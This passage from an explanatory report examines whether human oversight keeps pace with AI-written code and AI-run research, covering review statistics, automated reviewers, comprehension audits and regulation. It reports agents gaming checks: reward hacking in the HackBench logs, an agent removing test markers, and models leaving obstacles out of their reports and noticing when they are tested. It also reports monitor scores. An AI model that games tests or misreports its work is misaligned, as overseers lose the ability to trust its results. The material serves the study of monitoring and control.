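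| Direction from a person | Benchmark | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent's own choice | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

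Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and there was only one run without any direction. The chosen sources may have helped as much as the instructions did. A third benchmark, on bugs that quietly make training worse, gave a cleaner comparison. It was still too easy after five rounds, so Li and colleagues made two copies, continued working on both, and gave three further instructions for one of them. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the copy with the further instructions and 88.1 on the other. Specific direction from a person therefore helped much more than a single sentence saying what to build.

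The comparison with compilers has a weakness, though. A compiler follows fixed rules, and its developers have tested it on an enormous number of programs. A request in English leaves many decisions to the agent, so to stay in control, engineers have to check an agent's output more than they would a compiler's.

Others think control is weakening because checking can't keep pace. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand. The arithmetic is simple:

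review time = old review time × growth in code × share that people review

Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer. If one hour of review a day was enough before, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take eight hours, leaving no time for other work. An engineer who still spends one hour can give each line an eighth of the attention or read an eighth of the lines. If an automated reviewer completely took over three-quarters of the code, people would need two hours to review the rest.

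Some code needs more care than other code, because an error in a login page can do more harm than an error in a script that draws one chart. The calculation also doesn't show what a company will do when it runs out of reviewers. Anthropic predicts that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. People would keep control if the code waited until someone had read it, but their control would weaken if the company let code through without review.

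### What one company did with the extra code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before it merges. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

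The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI, 1.46 times, because they exclude changes that affected everyone in the same month. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

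Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company had before:

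| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. An approval without a comment is hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked.

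This does not seem to have let many more faults through. The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%.

These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they are the best evidence here that control can move to specifying and checking. They are weaker evidence that the checking is good enough. The merge rate shows little once the reviewers have changed, since a lenient reviewer also lets most changes through. Reversals count only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change, so they miss undiscovered security holes. He and colleagues point out that their measures also miss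 outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The results come from a single company, which the researchers chose partly because conditions there were unusually favourable to AI.

### Review in open-source projects

Studies of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, disagree about how often code is merged without review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI help had received no review or comment from anyone else. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the median project, almost no pull requests were merged without review in any month, whether people or agents had written them, and that the rate for agents' work was falling.

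The two results may differ because of how the researchers counted. *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project before combining the rates, so a few huge projects can't dominate the result. The share of all pull requests that go unreviewed can be high if some very active projects review almost nothing, even though most projects review almost everything. The two samples also differ.

Skipping review isn't always careless. Among projects that skip it, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that maintainers focus their reviews on changes they consider risky. That is sensible if they judge the risk correctly, but skipping review of tests is questionable because tests determine whether later changes pass.

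Agents' code may get more discussion than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than people's did, and still merged faster. More comments don't necessarily mean more human attention. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The evidence that human review is weakening is therefore strongest where there is the most new code, and review isn't weakening in software generally.

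### How well AI systems check AI systems

If people can't read all the code, the quality of automatic review matters a great deal. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

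The company's engineers had already missed these bugs, so a second reviewer that catches a third of them is well worth having. But the other two-thirds would still have reached the public, and Anthropic's account doesn't include a false-alarm rate. The test also added Claude to whatever checks people had already made, so it can't show how many bugs would get through if Claude replaced those people.

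Finding a mistake in a program may be easier than finding cheating in research. Li and colleagues tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 logs of AI agents doing research tasks, all of which contain reward hacking. In one log, an agent adds the test questions to its training data. A typical log has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a cheat. A monitoring model has to read the whole log and identify the commands that were part of the cheating.

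The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of flagged commands that really cheat, and recall, the share of cheating commands that the monitor finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a log contains one cheat and the monitor flags two commands, one of which is the cheat, its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67%. Li and colleagues averaged these scores over all the logs.

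| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Even the best monitor missed, on average, more than a quarter of the cheating commands in a log, so it isn't good enough to be the only check. It could still help a person a lot, since checking two or three flagged commands takes much less time than reading 264.

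HackBench may make monitoring look either easier or harder than it is in practice. In 128 of the logs, a model inserted cheating into honest work, and these invented cheats may not resemble real ones. The other 41 contain real cheating, but Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search the logs before people checked them, so cheating too subtle for that model is probably missing. The benchmark also has no honest logs, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor flags honest work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 logs contain cheating. A monitor that catches all 50 but also flags 10% of the honest logs raises 95 false alarms, and the people who handle its alarms may start to ignore them.

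Agents can also undermine checks, and attackers can exploit them. The agent that removed the markers a test relied on undermined that test without any attacker involved. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) showed that tampered benchmarks can lead self-modifying agents to write insecure code, though the attack's success depended on the model and the set-up.

Agents' reports are another weak point. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI found that when reporting on their work, its two newest models more often left out obstacles they had met. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. A manager who relies on an agent's summary would therefore have a less accurate picture of the work, even if the code were better.

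### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues think approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI made the developers worse at understanding the library, reading code and finding bugs, and did not save them significant time on average. If that holds more widely, heavy use of AI reduces people's ability to check AI-written code later.

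The proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles an oral exam. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research work and call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. They would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions, without AI answering for them. If they failed, the company would have to hold back every release that depends on the work until they could show that they understood it.

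Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share f of the company's work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of changes are badly understood, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% are, the same chance takes 90 audits. Auditing can reveal whether a company has a widespread problem, but it wouldn't reliably catch an isolated one.

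Bodkin and colleagues don't report trying this audit at a company. Even a perfect result would cover only part of the system, because they don't expect people to explain a model's weights or the root causes of its behaviour, which nobody in the industry can do. The audit is useful for the training process and the code around the model, which a person can understand given enough time.

Auditors would also need months of access to a company's code and staff. OpenAI has begun to allow something similar. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their task does not include assessing what the staff understand.

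### Laws on systems that change

Most safety rules are written for products that stay the same after a regulator examines and approves them, so a system that changes after approval needs different treatment. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much those people have to understand.

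Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules, if the company that provides a high-risk system modifies it substantially. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided the software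 still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans.

In both approaches, a person sets limits within which the details can vary. They suit a system whose weights change within a known task. They would be much harder to apply to a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because nobody could have listed its edits beforehand. A provider could instead decide in advance what the system may edit and which tests every edit must pass. That would be only as safe as the tests, and no automatic checker can both accept every good change to arbitrary code and reject every bad one.

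These rules also concern products, but AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, often to help build the next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules triggered by public release don't cover this use. When US bank regulators revised their guidance on checking financial models in 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI for now because it is new and changing fast.

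### Company thresholds for self-improvement

The most specific rules for AI research inside a company are therefore the ones companies write for themselves. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year, and in November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates models for AI self-improvement as well as for biological and cyber risks. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if its effect is roughly that of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

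In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three models in that family reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on the tests for this level. According to the card, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that meets the High threshold, while the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. Infobae also reports the rating for Astra.

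OpenAI wrote this threshold and judged its own model against it. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The question closely follows the 2025 definition of High, but 28 people is a small group, and their preference doesn't show how much more they get done with the model. The rating also falls far short of showing that the model can improve itself without people, since agents at OpenAI still failed to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

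The rating led OpenAI to add safeguards rather than stop. Infobae reports that before OpenAI expanded the model's use inside the company, it tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more strictly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors what models are doing and can stop them. Both GPT-6.2 models also reached Critical, a higher level, for cybersecurity, and OpenAI still released them with tighter restrictions. Control Room gives software part of the power to stop a task, which makes sense when a typical researcher's agents do several days' work in one day. People have to make sure that Control Room stops the right tasks and that the agents it monitors can't change it.
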